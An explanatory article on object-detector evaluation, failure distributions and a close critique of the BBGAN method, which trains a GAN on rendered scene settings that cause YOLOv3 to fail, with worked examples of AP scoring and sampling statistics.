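# Learning the Distribution of Object Detector Failures with Generative Models

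## Object detectors, their errors, and what a failure distribution is

An object detector takes an image and returns boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. Cars, robots and surveillance systems use detectors to locate people and vehicles, and analysts run them on aerial photographs. Developers normally test a detector on a fixed set of labelled photographs and report an average score. Researchers have also trained or steered generative models, which learn from examples to produce new samples, until they produce scenes on which the detector fails. *SADA* (Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem, 2020) presented an early example, BBGAN, which learned camera, light and colour settings under which YOLOv3, a popular detector at the time, did badly on rendered objects. Such a test yields a distribution of failures. How much testers can learn about the detector from that distribution depends on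 what they count as a failure and which scenes they started from.

### From image to boxes

Hamdi and colleagues treat a detector for K classes as a function that takes an image, as a long list of pixel values, and returns an N × K table of class scores and an N × 4 table of box coordinates, where N is the number of detected objects. Four numbers define a box, for example the coordinates of two opposite corners. In recent detectors, a box's confidence score, between 0 and 1, is usually the largest class score in its row. The user picks a cut-off, and the software discards every box that scores below it. Boxes with a confidence of 0.9 may or may not be right nine times in ten, so somebody has to check.

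Detectors of the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family compute all of this in one pass. *Communication-Efficient Model-Distributed Inference for CBRS Radar Detection at the Edge* (2026) describes how a backbone shrinks the image step by step into grids of features, a neck combines the grids, and a head predicts boxes and classes at several scales. For YOLOv8l, the large version of YOLOv8, *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) reports grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells. Each of these 8,400 cells proposes a box, so a car that covers dozens of cells gets many nearly identical boxes.

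Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicate boxes. It sorts the boxes of one class by confidence, keeps the top one, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the best remaining box. NMS cannot distinguish a duplicate from a correct box around a neighbouring object. If one cyclist rides close behind another and their true boxes overlap heavily, NMS may delete a correct box, and the system then misses a person the network had found. Some newer detectors don't need NMS. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained two heads side by side, one that learns from many boxes per object and one that learns to produce a single box for each. The single-box head needs no pruning afterwards, but its scores are slightly lower. On the COCO benchmark, whose scoring is explained below, Ultralytics reports 40.9 to 57.5 points across the five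 model sizes with NMS and 40.1 to 56.9 without it.

Several unrelated groups have used the name YOLO. Joseph Redmon and Ali Farhadi released YOLOv3 in 2018, with a backbone called Darknet-53 and predictions at several scales. According to *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026), the line then split into branches, with the Chinese company Meituan developing YOLOv6, the company Ultralytics developing YOLOv5, YOLOv8, YOLO11 and YOLO26, and other researchers developing YOLOv4, YOLOv7 and YOLOv10. A higher version number therefore doesn't reliably mean a newer model. YOLO26 came out in January 2026, and a university group in Nanjing published a "YOLOv14" that August. In November 2026 Ultralytics still listed YOLO26 as its latest YOLO release, and YOLO27 existed only as a preview without downloadable weights. On 2 December Ultralytics (2026) launched a separate line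 of vision-language models, which find objects from a plain-language description.

### Scoring one image

Whether a predicted box counts as correct depends on how much it overlaps the true box. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box around a car runs from pixel 100 to pixel 200 in both directions, an area of 10,000, and the predicted box is the same size but sits 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The predicted box is therefore correct under the common threshold of 0.5 but wrong under a threshold of 0.75.

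Suppose a street photograph shows that car, which we'll call B, and two others, A and C. The detector outputs five boxes, all labelled "car". Two of them, with confidences of 0.95 and 0.90, are on car A, and NMS deletes the less confident one, leaving four. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. We can see how they trade off by going down the list from highest to lowest confidence and recomputing both after each box.

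| Confidence | Where the box sits | Correct at IoU 0.5? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | car A, IoU 0.82 | yes | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 0.80 | a garden shed | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.60 | car B, IoU 0.67 | yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.30 | front part of car C, IoU 0.40 | no | 2/4 | 2/3 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. By convention, the precision at each recall level is the highest precision the detector reaches at that level or above. In this example, precision is 1 up to a recall of 1/3, 2/3 from there up to a recall of 2/3, and 0 beyond that, because the detector produces no correct box for car C. AP50, the AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, is therefore 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.56. Raising the threshold to 0.75 makes car B's box an error and lowers the AP to 0.33.

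On a real test set, the software pools the boxes from all images before sorting them, computes an AP for each class and averages over the classes. Many papers call the result mAP. COCO, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs, has 80 classes and also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A detector with a COCO score of 48 (out of 100) is therefore very different from one with an AP50 of 48. The calculation of the area under the curve also varies slightly. COCO's code samples the curve at 101 recall levels, which would give 0.554 for the photograph above, where the exact area is 0.556. *Can Large Language Models Optimize Pretrained Neural Network Weights?* (2026) cautions that software metrics with similar names can differ, and that results are comparable only when the images and settings are the same.

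AP also does not use a confidence cut-off, but a deployed system always does. With a cut-off of 0.7, the detector above does not report car B, although its AP includes credit for finding it.

The box on the shed is a false detection, a report of an object that is not there. Car C received a bad box, with the right class but too little overlap. If the detector had drawn a good box around C but labelled it "bus", the error would have been a wrong class. If it had returned nothing, the error would have been a miss. The scoring partly merges these types, because a bad box or a wrong class counts both as a false detection and as a miss of the unmatched car. Researchers have built finer schemes to separate them, which Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*. Derek Hoiem and colleagues separated box errors,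 confusions between similar classes and false detections on background, and a later tool called TIDE distinguishes six types.

Misses are a safety problem because an empty result looks the same whether or not the road is clear. Zimmermann and colleagues call this silent failure. They label an image unsafe if any person in it lacks a matching box at an IoU of 0.5. With a confidence cut-off of 0.5, YOLOv8l found 64.3% of the people in COCO's validation photographs. COCO contains many tiny and half-hidden people in crowds, so this figure does not estimate how often a car would overlook a pedestrian in front of it.

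### What an average score leaves out

Suppose two detectors both have 98% recall on a test set in which 4% of the pedestrians appear at night. The first misses 2% of pedestrians at random, by day and by night. The second finds every pedestrian by day but misses half of those at night. The night-time failure is a systematic error, meaning a combination of scene attributes on which the detector fails repeatedly, whatever the other details. No single average can distinguish this kind of error from random misses.

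Breaking the score down by condition helps only if the test set has enough images of each condition. Panev and colleagues point out that aerial benchmarks over-represent some kinds of scene, while others are scarce or correlated with another factor. If every snowy image comes from one town and one camera, a low score on snow could be caused by the snow, the town or the camera.

A good score on one collection of images is also a poor guide to the score on another. In *YOLOv14*, Lu, Jia and colleagues (2026) report that YOLOv12s, a small detector of the YOLO family, scores 47.6 points on COCO's validation photographs. When they gave the same photographs the harsh contrast and saturated colour of a video game, the score fell to 24.1. It was 28.5 on 2,000 frames from actual game engines, but those frames contain different objects at different sizes, so the restyled photographs make the cleaner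 comparison. Although the group was promoting its own competing detector, halving the score without moving any objects is a large effect, and it could not have been predicted from the original score.

### Changing the scene and changing the pixels

Most early work on making vision models fail changed pixels. An attacker adds a small pattern δ to an image x, so that x + δ looks the same as x to a person but the model gets it wrong. The attacker usually computes δ from the model's gradients, which requires access to the model's internals. In an image of 640 × 640 pixels with three colour channels, the attacker can adjust more than 1.2 million numbers.

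Changing the scene means adjusting far fewer numbers, called scene parameters, such as the camera's height, the direction of the light or the colour of the car. Hamdi and colleagues use eight, each within a fixed range, and a rendering program turns each combination of values into a picture. The renderer is too complicated to differentiate, so they treat it and the detector together as a black box that takes parameter values and returns a score. They argue that a changed viewpoint or changed light is more likely to occur in nature than a tuned pixel pattern, and that an engineer can interpret the result. Knowing that a detector fails when the camera looks down steeply suggests a remedy, which a field of noise does not.

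Scene changes, though, can make it harder for the tester to decide whether the detector made a mistake, because a new viewpoint can hide the object or make it look so odd that a person would hesitate too. A small δ avoids this problem because, by construction, it does not change the right answer.

### Generative models in brief

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a random vector z into a sample. The discriminator D receives either a training example or a generated sample and outputs the probability that it is a training example. Training looks for

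min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where the first average runs over training examples x and the second over random vectors z. D raises the sum by telling the two apart, and G lowers it by producing samples that D takes for training examples. In the ideal case the contest settles when the generator reproduces the training distribution. In practice a generator may settle on a few kinds of sample that pass and never produce the rest, which researchers call mode collapse. In a search for failures that would mean finding the same weakness over and over. The samples need not be images. BBGAN's generator outputs scene parameters, and the renderer does the drawing.

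A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the software mixes real images with random noise at many strengths, and a network learns to predict the noise in each mixture. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. Because the image forms gradually, users can steer it along the way. They can guide each step with a text prompt, hold most of a photograph fixed and regenerate one region, or use a detector's signal to push the image towards failure. However, Panev and colleagues note that text-guided models often deviate from the prompt, and that generative image models do not supply true boxes, which a renderer can compute from the positions it was given. Someone therefore has to check and label the image before the detector's output on it can be counted as an error.

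### From a failure set to a failure distribution

Let x be a scene, and let Q(x) be a score that is high when the detector does well on x. For a scene with one object, Q could be the confidence the detector assigns to the object's true class. The failure set contains every scene with Q(x) ≤ ε, where ε is a threshold the tester chooses.

The tester also chooses Q, and this choice affects which photographs count as failures. Zimmermann and colleagues' rule fits the definition if ε = 0 and Q is 1 when every person has a matching box and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, a photograph in which the detector finds nineteen of twenty people is a failure. It would pass if Q were the share of people found and ε were 0.5.

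The failure set says which scenes go wrong and nothing about how common they are. That information comes from the base distribution p(x), the distribution of scenes before any selection for failure, such as uniform sampling or real traffic. The probability of failure, P(fail), is the total probability that p gives to the failure set. The failure distribution is then

p(x | fail) = p(x) · 1[Q(x) ≤ ε] / P(fail)

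where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. In words: strike out every scene that the detector handles, keep the relative frequencies of the rest, and rescale them to sum to one.

Hamdi and colleagues define a "fooling distribution" by the condition Q ≤ ε within the allowed range of parameters. Taken literally, this condition specifies only the set of failures, and many distributions could assign probabilities over that set. Their procedure determines the probabilities by sampling settings uniformly and then selecting the worst. The base distribution is therefore uniform, which is convenient for a search but would describe real roads poorly.

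A toy example shows how much the failure distribution depends on the base distribution. A detector is run on images of a car from four camera angles, and a confidence of 0.3 or less counts as failure. It fails from the rear and from overhead. Three testers use different base distributions: one samples the angles uniformly, one uses a street camera, and one uses a drone. Each cell gives an angle's share of the images before selection and, after the arrow, its share of the failures.

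| Camera angle | Confidence | Uniform | Street camera | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.92 | 25% → 0% | 50% → 0% | 2% → 0% |
| Side | 0.88 | 25% → 0% | 30% → 0% | 6% → 0% |
| Rear | 0.25 | 25% → 50% | 19% → 95% | 2% → 2% |
| Overhead | 0.10 | 25% → 50% | 1% → 5% | 90% → 98% |
| P(fail) | | 50% | 20% | 92% |

The detector and its failure set are the same in all three columns. The tester who samples uniformly would conclude that the rear and overhead views deserve equal attention. But nearly all failures occur in rear views for the street camera and in overhead views for the drone. Reweighting can adapt failures found under one base distribution to another, but only if the real frequencies are known.

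### Finding, sampling and counting failures

People who search for detector failures may have different goals. Finding a single failure is an optimisation problem, where the aim is to find the x with the lowest Q(x). One valid example proves that the weakness exists, which may be all a developer needs to start fixing it. But in the toy case, this search would return the overhead view every time because 0.10 is the lowest score, and the owner of the street camera would learn nothing about the rear.

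Sampling many failures means drawing from p(x | fail), where variety matters as much as success. The attack fooling rate (AFR) is the share of generated scenes on which the detector fails. Coverage is how much of the failure distribution the generator reproduces. A high AFR is not evidence of high coverage. For example, a generator that produces only overhead views has an AFR of 100%, but it misses half of the failure distribution under uniform sampling and 95% of it for the street camera.

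The failure rate is P(fail) under the base distribution p that matters in use. The direct way to estimate it is to draw N scenes from p and divide the number of failures by N. This works well unless failures are rare. If the detector fails on one scene in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 scenes contains one failure on average and has about a 37% chance of containing none. Estimating the rate to within about 10% of its true value (one standard error) takes around a million scenes. The need for such large samples is one reason to believe Zimmermann and colleagues, who argue that test-set accuracy alone cannot provide the evidence expected at Safety Integrity Level 4, the strictest grade in functional-safety standards.

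A generator that produces failures directly can avoid the need for the million samples when the goal is to find or sample failures. It does not by itself give the failure rate, because dividing by P(fail) removes that information. A detector that fails on one scene in five can have the same failure distribution as one that fails on one in fifty thousand.

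## How BBGAN learns scene settings that fool YOLOv3

Hamdi and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia wanted to sample YOLOv3's failures, not just find the worst one. They posted their method in 2018 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2020. They render thousands of random scenes, run YOLOv3 on each, keep the settings that gave the lowest scores, and train a GAN to produce more settings like those. The GAN receives no images, and the detector influences it only by determining which settings become training examples.

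The letters BB stand for "black-box", because the method only queries the renderer and the detector. A student project by Halfvordsson, Nordh and colleagues (2019), *Generative Adversarial Networks for Object Detection in AD/ADAS Functions*, used the same name for a "Bounding Box GAN", which improves a detector's training data instead of searching for failures. It turns daytime photographs of traffic signs into night-time ones. Training a YOLO detector on the converted photographs raised its precision on real night images from 0.70 to 0.81.

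### The SADA framework

SADA is short for Semantic Adversarial Diagnostic Attacks. The attacks are semantic because they change quantities with a meaning, such as the height of a camera, and diagnostic because the aim is to learn the whole distribution of failures. The framework has an environment E, an agent A and an adversary G. A list of numbers μ, the scene parameters, defines the environment. At each time step the environment gives the agent an observation, the agent acts, and the environment returns a reward and updates its state. The score is the sum of the rewards over the T steps of an episode:

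Q(A, E_μ) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

An attack succeeds if the agent's score, Q, is at or below the threshold ε. The terms "agent" and "environment" come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains to raise its score. In SADA, the agent stays fixed, and the adversary learns to choose environments in which the agent scores badly.

An object detector is the simplest agent, because its episode lasts one step. Hamdi and colleagues also applied BBGAN to a simulated self-driving car, with μ setting the weather and the camera's height and tilt, and to a racing drone, with μ setting the shape of the track. Even a pixel attack on an image classifier fits the scheme if μ holds the noise added to each pixel.

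The adversary's goal, as Hamdi and colleagues write it, has two parts:

minimise over G: E[Q(A, E_μ)] for μ drawn from G, such that the settings G produces are exactly the settings that fail

The second part is too strict to enforce, so BBGAN relaxes it and lets the adversary produce any subset of the failing settings, but nothing else.

Neither version of the objective requires the generator to match the failure distribution defined in the previous section. The toy detector in that section scored 0.25 on rear views and 0.10 on overhead views. A generator that produces each view half the time has an average score of 0.175. One that produces 99% overhead views and 1% rear views also covers both failing angles, but its average is 0.1015, so it does better under the strict objective. Under the relaxed objective, mode collapse onto the worst scene is optimal, because a generator that produces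 only overhead views satisfies the constraint and has the lowest possible average, 0.10. Any variety in BBGAN's output has to come from how the GAN trains, because the stated goal does not require it.

### Eight numbers and one score

For the detector, μ contains eight numbers, which the instructions that Hamdi and colleagues published with their code list in full:

- the distance from the camera to the object
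- the camera's azimuth (its direction around the object) and its pitch (its angle above or below)
- the azimuth and pitch of the light
- the red, green and blue values of the object's colour

The open-source program Blender turns these numbers into a picture. The scene is an open plaza in a city with one object in the middle. The camera and a spotlight point at the object's centre, so the object stays in the middle of the picture. The spotlight's strength and distance are fixed, and every object has the same semi-metallic surface. The group rescaled each parameter to run from −1 to 1, so each scene is a point in an eight-dimensional cube.

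The objects are 100 three-dimensional models from 12 classes: aeroplane, bench, bicycle, boat, bottle, bus, car, chair, dining table, motorbike, train and truck. The researchers replaced two of their original classes, sofas and television monitors, because YOLOv3 did not detect them properly. They report a score of at least 0.4 for the classes they kept. This precaution is sensible, because an object that YOLOv3 cannot recognise from any angle is no use for studying the effect of camera angle. However, 0.4 is a low minimum when the threshold for failure is 0.3.

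Q is the highest confidence that YOLOv3 gives to the object's true class in any of its top boxes, and a scene counts as a failure when Q ≤ 0.3. The threshold follows an earlier attack on Faster R-CNN, another detector. A scene with a truck is a failure if YOLOv3 returns nothing, but also if it draws a perfect box around the truck and labels it "bus" with a confidence of 0.9, unless some other box has "truck" above 0.3. Q therefore doesn't distinguish missed objects from misclassified ones, and a tester has to look at the detector's output to tell them apart.

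Q uses only the confidence of a detection and ignores the position of the box, even though Blender can compute the true box. It therefore measures recognition more than localisation. A "truck" box that covers half the truck, with an IoU of 0.4, would pass if its confidence were 0.5. So would a false "truck" box on a building at the back of the plaza, even if YOLOv3 had missed the real truck. Such cases are probably uncommon with a single large object in the centre of the picture.

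### From 20,000 scenes to 100 examples

For each class, Hamdi and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. They draw 20,000 settings uniformly from the cube. Over the 12 classes this makes 240,000.
2. For each setting, the software picks one of the class's models at random and Blender renders it. YOLOv3 runs on the picture, and the software stores the eight numbers with the score Q.
3. A filter, which they call the inducer, sorts the settings by score and keeps the 100 lowest. These form the induced set.
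4. They train a GAN on the induced set. Its generator and its discriminator are both plain networks of two layers, far smaller than anything that draws images.

After training, the generator turns a random vector into eight scene parameters. To test it, the group drew 250 settings per class, rendered them with newly chosen models and counted the failures. The AFR averaged 74.5% over the 12 classes.

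The example commands in the published code use a smaller set of 10,000 images and an induced set of 50, but they keep the same proportion, the worst 0.5% of scenes. They train the GAN for 600 steps with 32 examples each, or 19,200 examples in total, so each of the 50 settings is used about 384 times if every step uses one batch.

Choosing the model at random in the second step adds noise to the selection. A class has about eight models on average, and some are harder to recognise than others. The stored record pairs the score with the eight scene parameters, and the GAN trains on those parameters alone, so a setting can enter the induced set because of the model rather than the camera or the light. In the worst case, one of eight truck models would fail from every angle. It would appear in about 2,500 of the 20,000 scenes and could fill the induced set with settings scattered across the cube.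 The GAN would then learn nothing about which camera angles are difficult. Rendering each setting with every model and averaging the scores would remove this noise, but would take about eight times as much computation.

### A loss without the detector in it

The loss that Hamdi and colleagues use is the ordinary GAN loss with scene parameters in place of images:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(μ)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

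where the first average now runs over the settings μ in the induced set S.

This formula depends on the detector only through the induced set. It does not include Q, YOLOv3, Blender or the threshold. If the induced set were replaced with 100 settings on which YOLOv3 did well, the same code would train the generator to produce easy scenes. Changing YOLOv3 halfway through training would not affect the generator.

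Improving the generator, G, requires calculating how a small change in its weights changes the loss. This calculation runs only through G and the discriminator, D, which are both small differentiable networks, so the method can treat the renderer and the detector as a black box. The 20,000 scenes also do not depend on one another, so many computers can render them at once. Bayesian optimisation, which the paper compares with BBGAN, uses earlier scores to choose each new setting, so it has to wait for those scores.

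The generator gets no direct penalty for producing a scene that YOLOv3 handles well. Suppose YOLOv3 fails on high rear and high front views but not on high side views. A smooth generator that produces both kinds of failure tends to produce some side views as well. D can discourage these only because the induced set contains no side views, and their absence from 100 examples is weak evidence that YOLOv3 handles them. Dividing each of the eight parameters into a low and a high half gives 2⁸ = 256 regions, so 100 examples would leave most regions empty even if YOLOv3 failed in all of them.

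BBGAN trains its GAN only on the induced set and discards the other 19,900 settings in the pool, although these include thousands of scenes where YOLOv3 succeeded, which would show where the failure set ends. Two of the group's comparison methods, a support vector machine and a Gaussian process regression, use the whole pool. They learn to predict the score from the eight numbers, and a program can then pick the random settings with the lowest predicted scores.

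GAN theory is also an odd fit for so few examples, because a perfect generator would only reproduce the 100 training points. New settings appear because the generator is imperfect and fills in between the examples. Hamdi and colleagues checked this by comparing four generated settings, for a truck, a car, an aeroplane and a boat, with the closest setting in the training data. The distances were 0.76, 0.60, 0.81 and 0.56, so none of the four was a copy. For comparison, two random points in the cube are typically about 2.3 apart. Each new setting must still be rendered to test whether it also fools YOLOv3.

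### Boosting and the cross-entropy method

A second version of BBGAN trains several generators in a row. After the first generator, G₀, has finished training, the group samples settings from it, renders and scores them, and adds them to the pool. The inducer then picks the 100 lowest scores from the larger pool, and a new generator, G₁, trains on those. The step can be repeated, and the last generator is the final result. In symbols, with Ω for the pool and N for its original size:

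Ω₀ = N settings drawn uniformly

Ωₖ₊₁ = Ωₖ together with βN settings drawn from Gₖ

The boosting rate β determines how much weight the previous generator's samples have in the next pool. The researchers found that low values made little difference because the 100 worst settings stayed mostly the same, so they used 0.5. For a pool of 20,000 settings, this means adding 10,000 samples from the generator. Rendering that many at every stage takes a lot of computation, so they rendered 2,000, a tenth of the pool's size, and added each one five times.

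That shortcut may greatly reduce the variety of the induced set. If the five copies stay in the pool as separate entries, they have the same score and are adjacent in the sorted list, so an induced set of 100 could contain as few as 20 different settings. Boosting raised the average AFR to 80.5%, but a generator can raise its AFR by concentrating on a smaller region.

BBGAN's boosting is named after AdaBoost, which trains a series of weak classifiers, giving more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and combines all their predictions. BBGAN does almost the reverse, adding more of what the previous generator already produces and keeping only the last generator.

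A closer relative is the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the late 1990s to estimate the probability of rare events and then extended to optimisation. It starts with a sampler q(x; θ) that has adjustable parameters θ, such as the mean and spread of a Gaussian. Each round draws scenes from the sampler, keeps those that score at or below a cut-off γ, and refits the sampler to them. In the optimisation version, γ is set to keep the lowest-scoring few per cent, so it falls from round to round and the sampler closes in on the lowest score.

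The version for rare events has two extra safeguards. It never lets γ fall below the failure threshold ε, so once the sampler produces enough failures, every failure counts, severe or mild. It also weights each scene when it refits:

new θ = the θ that maximises Σ w(x) · 1[Q(x) ≤ γ] · log q(x; θ), with w(x) = p(x) / q(x; old θ)

Here p is the base distribution, and the sum runs over the scenes drawn in the current round. The weight corrects for the old sampler's bias towards some scenes. A scene that the sampler produces three times as often as the base distribution gets a weight of one third.

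Without the weights, the second generator would learn the wrong distribution of the toy detector's failures. A pool of 1,000 uniform scenes contains 250 from each of the four angles, so it has 250 rear failures and 250 overhead failures. Suppose the first generator produces 80% overhead views and 20% rear views, and the tester adds 500 of its samples. The pool now has 650 overhead failures and 350 rear failures, so a second generator that learned from all of them would produce 65% overhead views instead of the correct 50%. With weights, each generated overhead scene counts as 0.25/0.80 = 0.3125 and each generated rear scene as 0.25/0.20 = 1.25. The 400 generated overhead scenes then count as 125 in total, as do the 100 generated rear scenes, so overhead views again make up 50% of the failures.

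BBGAN's boosting uses no weights and no floor at ε. In the toy pool, it would select the 100 settings with the lowest scores, all of them overhead views. It therefore resembles the version for optimisation, with a GAN in place of the Gaussian. Adding the weights would not be easy, because they require the probability q(x) of each generated setting, and a GAN produces samples without their probabilities.

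One of the group's comparison methods, a Gaussian fitted to the same induced set, can be seen as a single round of the cross-entropy method for optimisation. Its AFR averaged 47.0%, hardly better than the 45.7% for uniform sampling. But the cross-entropy method normally needs several rounds, and the published results include only one for the Gaussian. They show that a GAN achieves a higher AFR than a Gaussian after one round, but not how boosted BBGAN would compare with a Gaussian given the same extra renders.

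### Testing the convergence argument

Hamdi and colleagues argue in three steps that BBGAN learns the true fooling distribution as the induced set grows without limit. First, they replace the score with max(0, Q − ε), which is zero for every failing scene and positive for every other scene, so all failures are equally good solutions when minimising it. Second, they cite a theorem that ever denser exhaustive search reaches the best possible value, and conclude that the best samples eventually fill the entire failure set. Third, they rely on the original theory of GANs, in which an ideal generator reproduces its training distribution, so the generator represents the failures if the induced set does.

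The group calls this an empirical proof, but it describes a different procedure from the one they ran, because they fixed the induced set at 100 settings in every experiment. The table shows what 100 settings means for some of their tasks. Its last two columns follow from the failure rates they report for the full pools.

| Task | Scenes in the pool | Failure rate | Failures in the pool | Share in the induced set |
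|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, average of 12 classes | 20,000 | 37.1% | 7,420 | 1.3% |
| YOLOv3, bicycle | 20,000 | 14.6% | 2,920 | 3.4% |
| YOLOv3, truck | 20,000 | 56.8% | 11,360 | 0.9% |
| Car driving straight ahead | 1,000 | 10.6% | 106 | 94% |
| Car driving between two points | 1,000 | 46.3% | 463 | 22% |
| Drone race, five anchor points | 1,000 | 15.8% | 158 | 63% |

For the car driving straight ahead, the induced set contains nearly every known failure, and the argument fairly describes the data, though not the sample size. For YOLOv3, the GAN trains on about one in 74 known failures. The group notes that the number of examples needed depends on how many parameters there are, yet the eight-parameter detector task uses no more examples than the three-parameter driving task.

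The 100 settings are also not a random sample of the failures. The inducer picks the settings with the lowest raw scores, whereas scores of 0.29 and 0 count as equal in the argument. A system that acts only on boxes above 0.3 would miss the object in both scenes. If mild failures occur mainly in dim light and severe ones mainly in views from above, the generator will produce views from above, and a developer who relies on it will overlook the failures in dim light.

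Rendering more scenes would make this worse. With the induced set fixed at 100, a pool of 200,000 would leave the most extreme 0.05% of scenes instead of 0.5%. Keeping more of the pool would fix this without extra rendering, because all 7,420 failures were already saved with their scores.

How severe the selection is depends on ties. If the software's confidence cut-off removes every box for the true class, Q is exactly zero, and many scenes may share that score. If 3,000 of the 7,420 failures did, the lowest 100 scores would all be zero, and choosing among those 3,000 scenes would require another rule. Neither the paper nor the instructions for the code give one. A typical sorting routine would keep tied scenes in the order they were rendered, which is random with respect to camera, light and colour. The induced set would then be a fair sample of the total failures and contain no partial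 ones. If the software kept even the lowest-confidence boxes, there would be few ties, and the order would depend on differences too small to matter in practice, such as a confidence of 0.0003 rather than 0.0004.

For samples from the Gaussian fitted to the induced set, the group reports an average standard deviation of 0.548 per parameter, against 0.577 for the whole pool. The 100 worst settings were therefore spread almost as widely along each axis as random ones. Random picks among many tied settings, the random choice of models, or several separate regions of failure would each produce this pattern, and the averages do not show which explanation is right.

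A generator that reproduced the induced set would have a spread close to 0.55, but BBGAN's was 0.119. The GAN lost most of the variety in even the 100 examples it had.

Rejection sampling is a much simpler way to obtain the failure distribution promised in the argument. It draws scenes from the base distribution and discards those that YOLOv3 handles. The remaining scenes are an exact sample from the failure distribution, however small the pool. By the end of their second step, Hamdi and colleagues had only to delete the scenes with a score above 0.3 to complete this process. They had thousands of exact samples for each class before they trained any network.

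A trained generator is useful when failures are rare or each trial is slow. One driving episode took about 15 minutes, so a pool of 1,000 required 250 hours of simulation. With a failure rate of 10.6% on the straight road, uniform sampling takes more than two hours on average to find one more failure, while a generator that always caused a failure would take 15 minutes. A generator could save much less time for YOLOv3 in the plaza, because more than a third of random pictures already fooled it.

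## What BBGAN found about YOLOv3, and how far it transferred

BBGAN's AFR averages 74.5%, or 80.5% with boosting, but varies widely between classes. Hamdi and colleagues tested every method on 250 settings per class. In the table below, "pool" is the original set of 20,000 scenes per class, and "random" is a separate uniform sample.

| Class | Pool | Random | Bayesian optimisation | BBGAN | BBGAN, boosted |
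|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 8.6% | 11.3% | 9.2% | 13.2% | 33.0% |
| Bench | 35.2% | 42.7% | 42.0% | 91.6% | 82.4% |
| Bicycle | 14.6% | 18.6% | 48.0% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Boat | 33.4% | 41.8% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 78.8% |
| Bottle | 22.5% | 28.4% | 32.4% | 54.4% | 67.4% |
| Bus | 53.1% | 65.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Car | 39.8% | 49.9% | 42.0% | 81.6% | 67.4% |
| Chair | 44.1% | 55.3% | 75.6% | 93.2% | 100% |
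| Dining table | 46.1% | 56.4% | 58.4% | 99.2% | 90.2% |
| Motorbike | 32.5% | 40.3% | 52.0% | 45.2% | 82.0% |
| Train | 58.1% | 72.8% | 77.2% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Truck | 56.8% | 70.8% | 75.6% | 90.8% | 100% |
| Average | 37.1% | 46.2% | 56.1% | 74.5% | 80.5% |

With 250 scenes, the standard error for one class is about three percentage points, so most of BBGAN's gains over random sampling are real. The exceptions are aeroplanes and motorbikes, where plain BBGAN did little or no better than random. Bayesian optimisation scored higher than plain BBGAN on bicycles and motorbikes, although it used only 10,000 renders per class. The paper's claim that its approach consistently outperforms the alternatives is true of the boosted version in every class, but not of the plain one.

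Boosting raised the AFR in seven classes and lowered it in five. It rose by 36.8 points for motorbikes, more than half of the net gain over all 12 classes, and fell by 14.2 points for cars. A fall that large is unlikely to be due to the random choice of test scenes, but it might be due to randomness in training, because two GANs trained on the same data can learn different distributions. The published table has only one figure per class, with no spread over repeated training runs.

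Hamdi and colleagues also offer a proof that boosting never raises the detector's average score. The proof assumes that the induced set is as large as the batch of generated samples added to the pool, but in the experiments the induced set had 100 settings and the batch had 10,000. It also assumes that a generator's scenes score about as low as the scenes it learned from. Every class had far more than 100 failures in its pool, so all the training examples were failures, but only 13.2% of the scenes from the aeroplane generator were failures.

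### Two figures for the same failure rate

The random sample has a higher failure rate than the pool in every class, by a factor of 1.21 to 1.31, although both come from uniform sampling and should have nearly the same rate. The gap averages 9.1 points, about ten times what sampling noise would produce with 250 scenes per class. The factor also varies too little between classes to be noise, which would typically move the ratio by 0.2 in either direction in the aeroplane class alone.

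Most of the random-sampling figures can't be simple counts out of 250, since those would be multiples of 0.4%, and 11.3% and 42.7% are not. The paper's main table also differs, giving random sampling an average of 45.7% and a bicycle figure of 13.3%, compared with 18.6% in the detailed table.

A counting error could produce a constant factor. For example, if a fifth of each pool had no usable score but still counted in the total, the true rate would be 1.25 times the reported one. This is only a guess, but results from the other methods also support the higher figure. A Gaussian fitted to the induced set, whose samples are spread almost as widely as uniform ones, had an AFR of 47.0%.

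BBGAN doubled the failure rate if the baseline is 37.1%, but multiplied it by only 1.6 if the baseline is 46.2%. At the higher baseline, an average pool contained about 9,200 failures, so the 100 training settings were an even smaller share of them than the reported rate implies.

### A high failure rate from a narrow generator

The group measured variety by averaging the standard deviations of the eight scene parameters, which gives about 0.577 for uniform sampling.

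| Method | Learns from | AFR | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | nothing | 46.2% | 0.584 |
| Support vector machine | whole pool | 45.8% | 0.576 |
| Gaussian process regression | whole pool | 45.3% | 0.492 |
| One Gaussian | induced set | 47.0% | 0.548 |
| Mixture of 10 Gaussians | induced set | 49.0% | 0.567 |
| Mixture of 50 Gaussians | induced set | 47.8% | 0.573 |
| Bayesian optimisation | its own 10,000 renders | 56.1% | 0.540 |
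| BBGAN | induced set | 74.5% | 0.119 |
| BBGAN, boosted | induced sets from enlarged pools | 80.5% | 0.100 |

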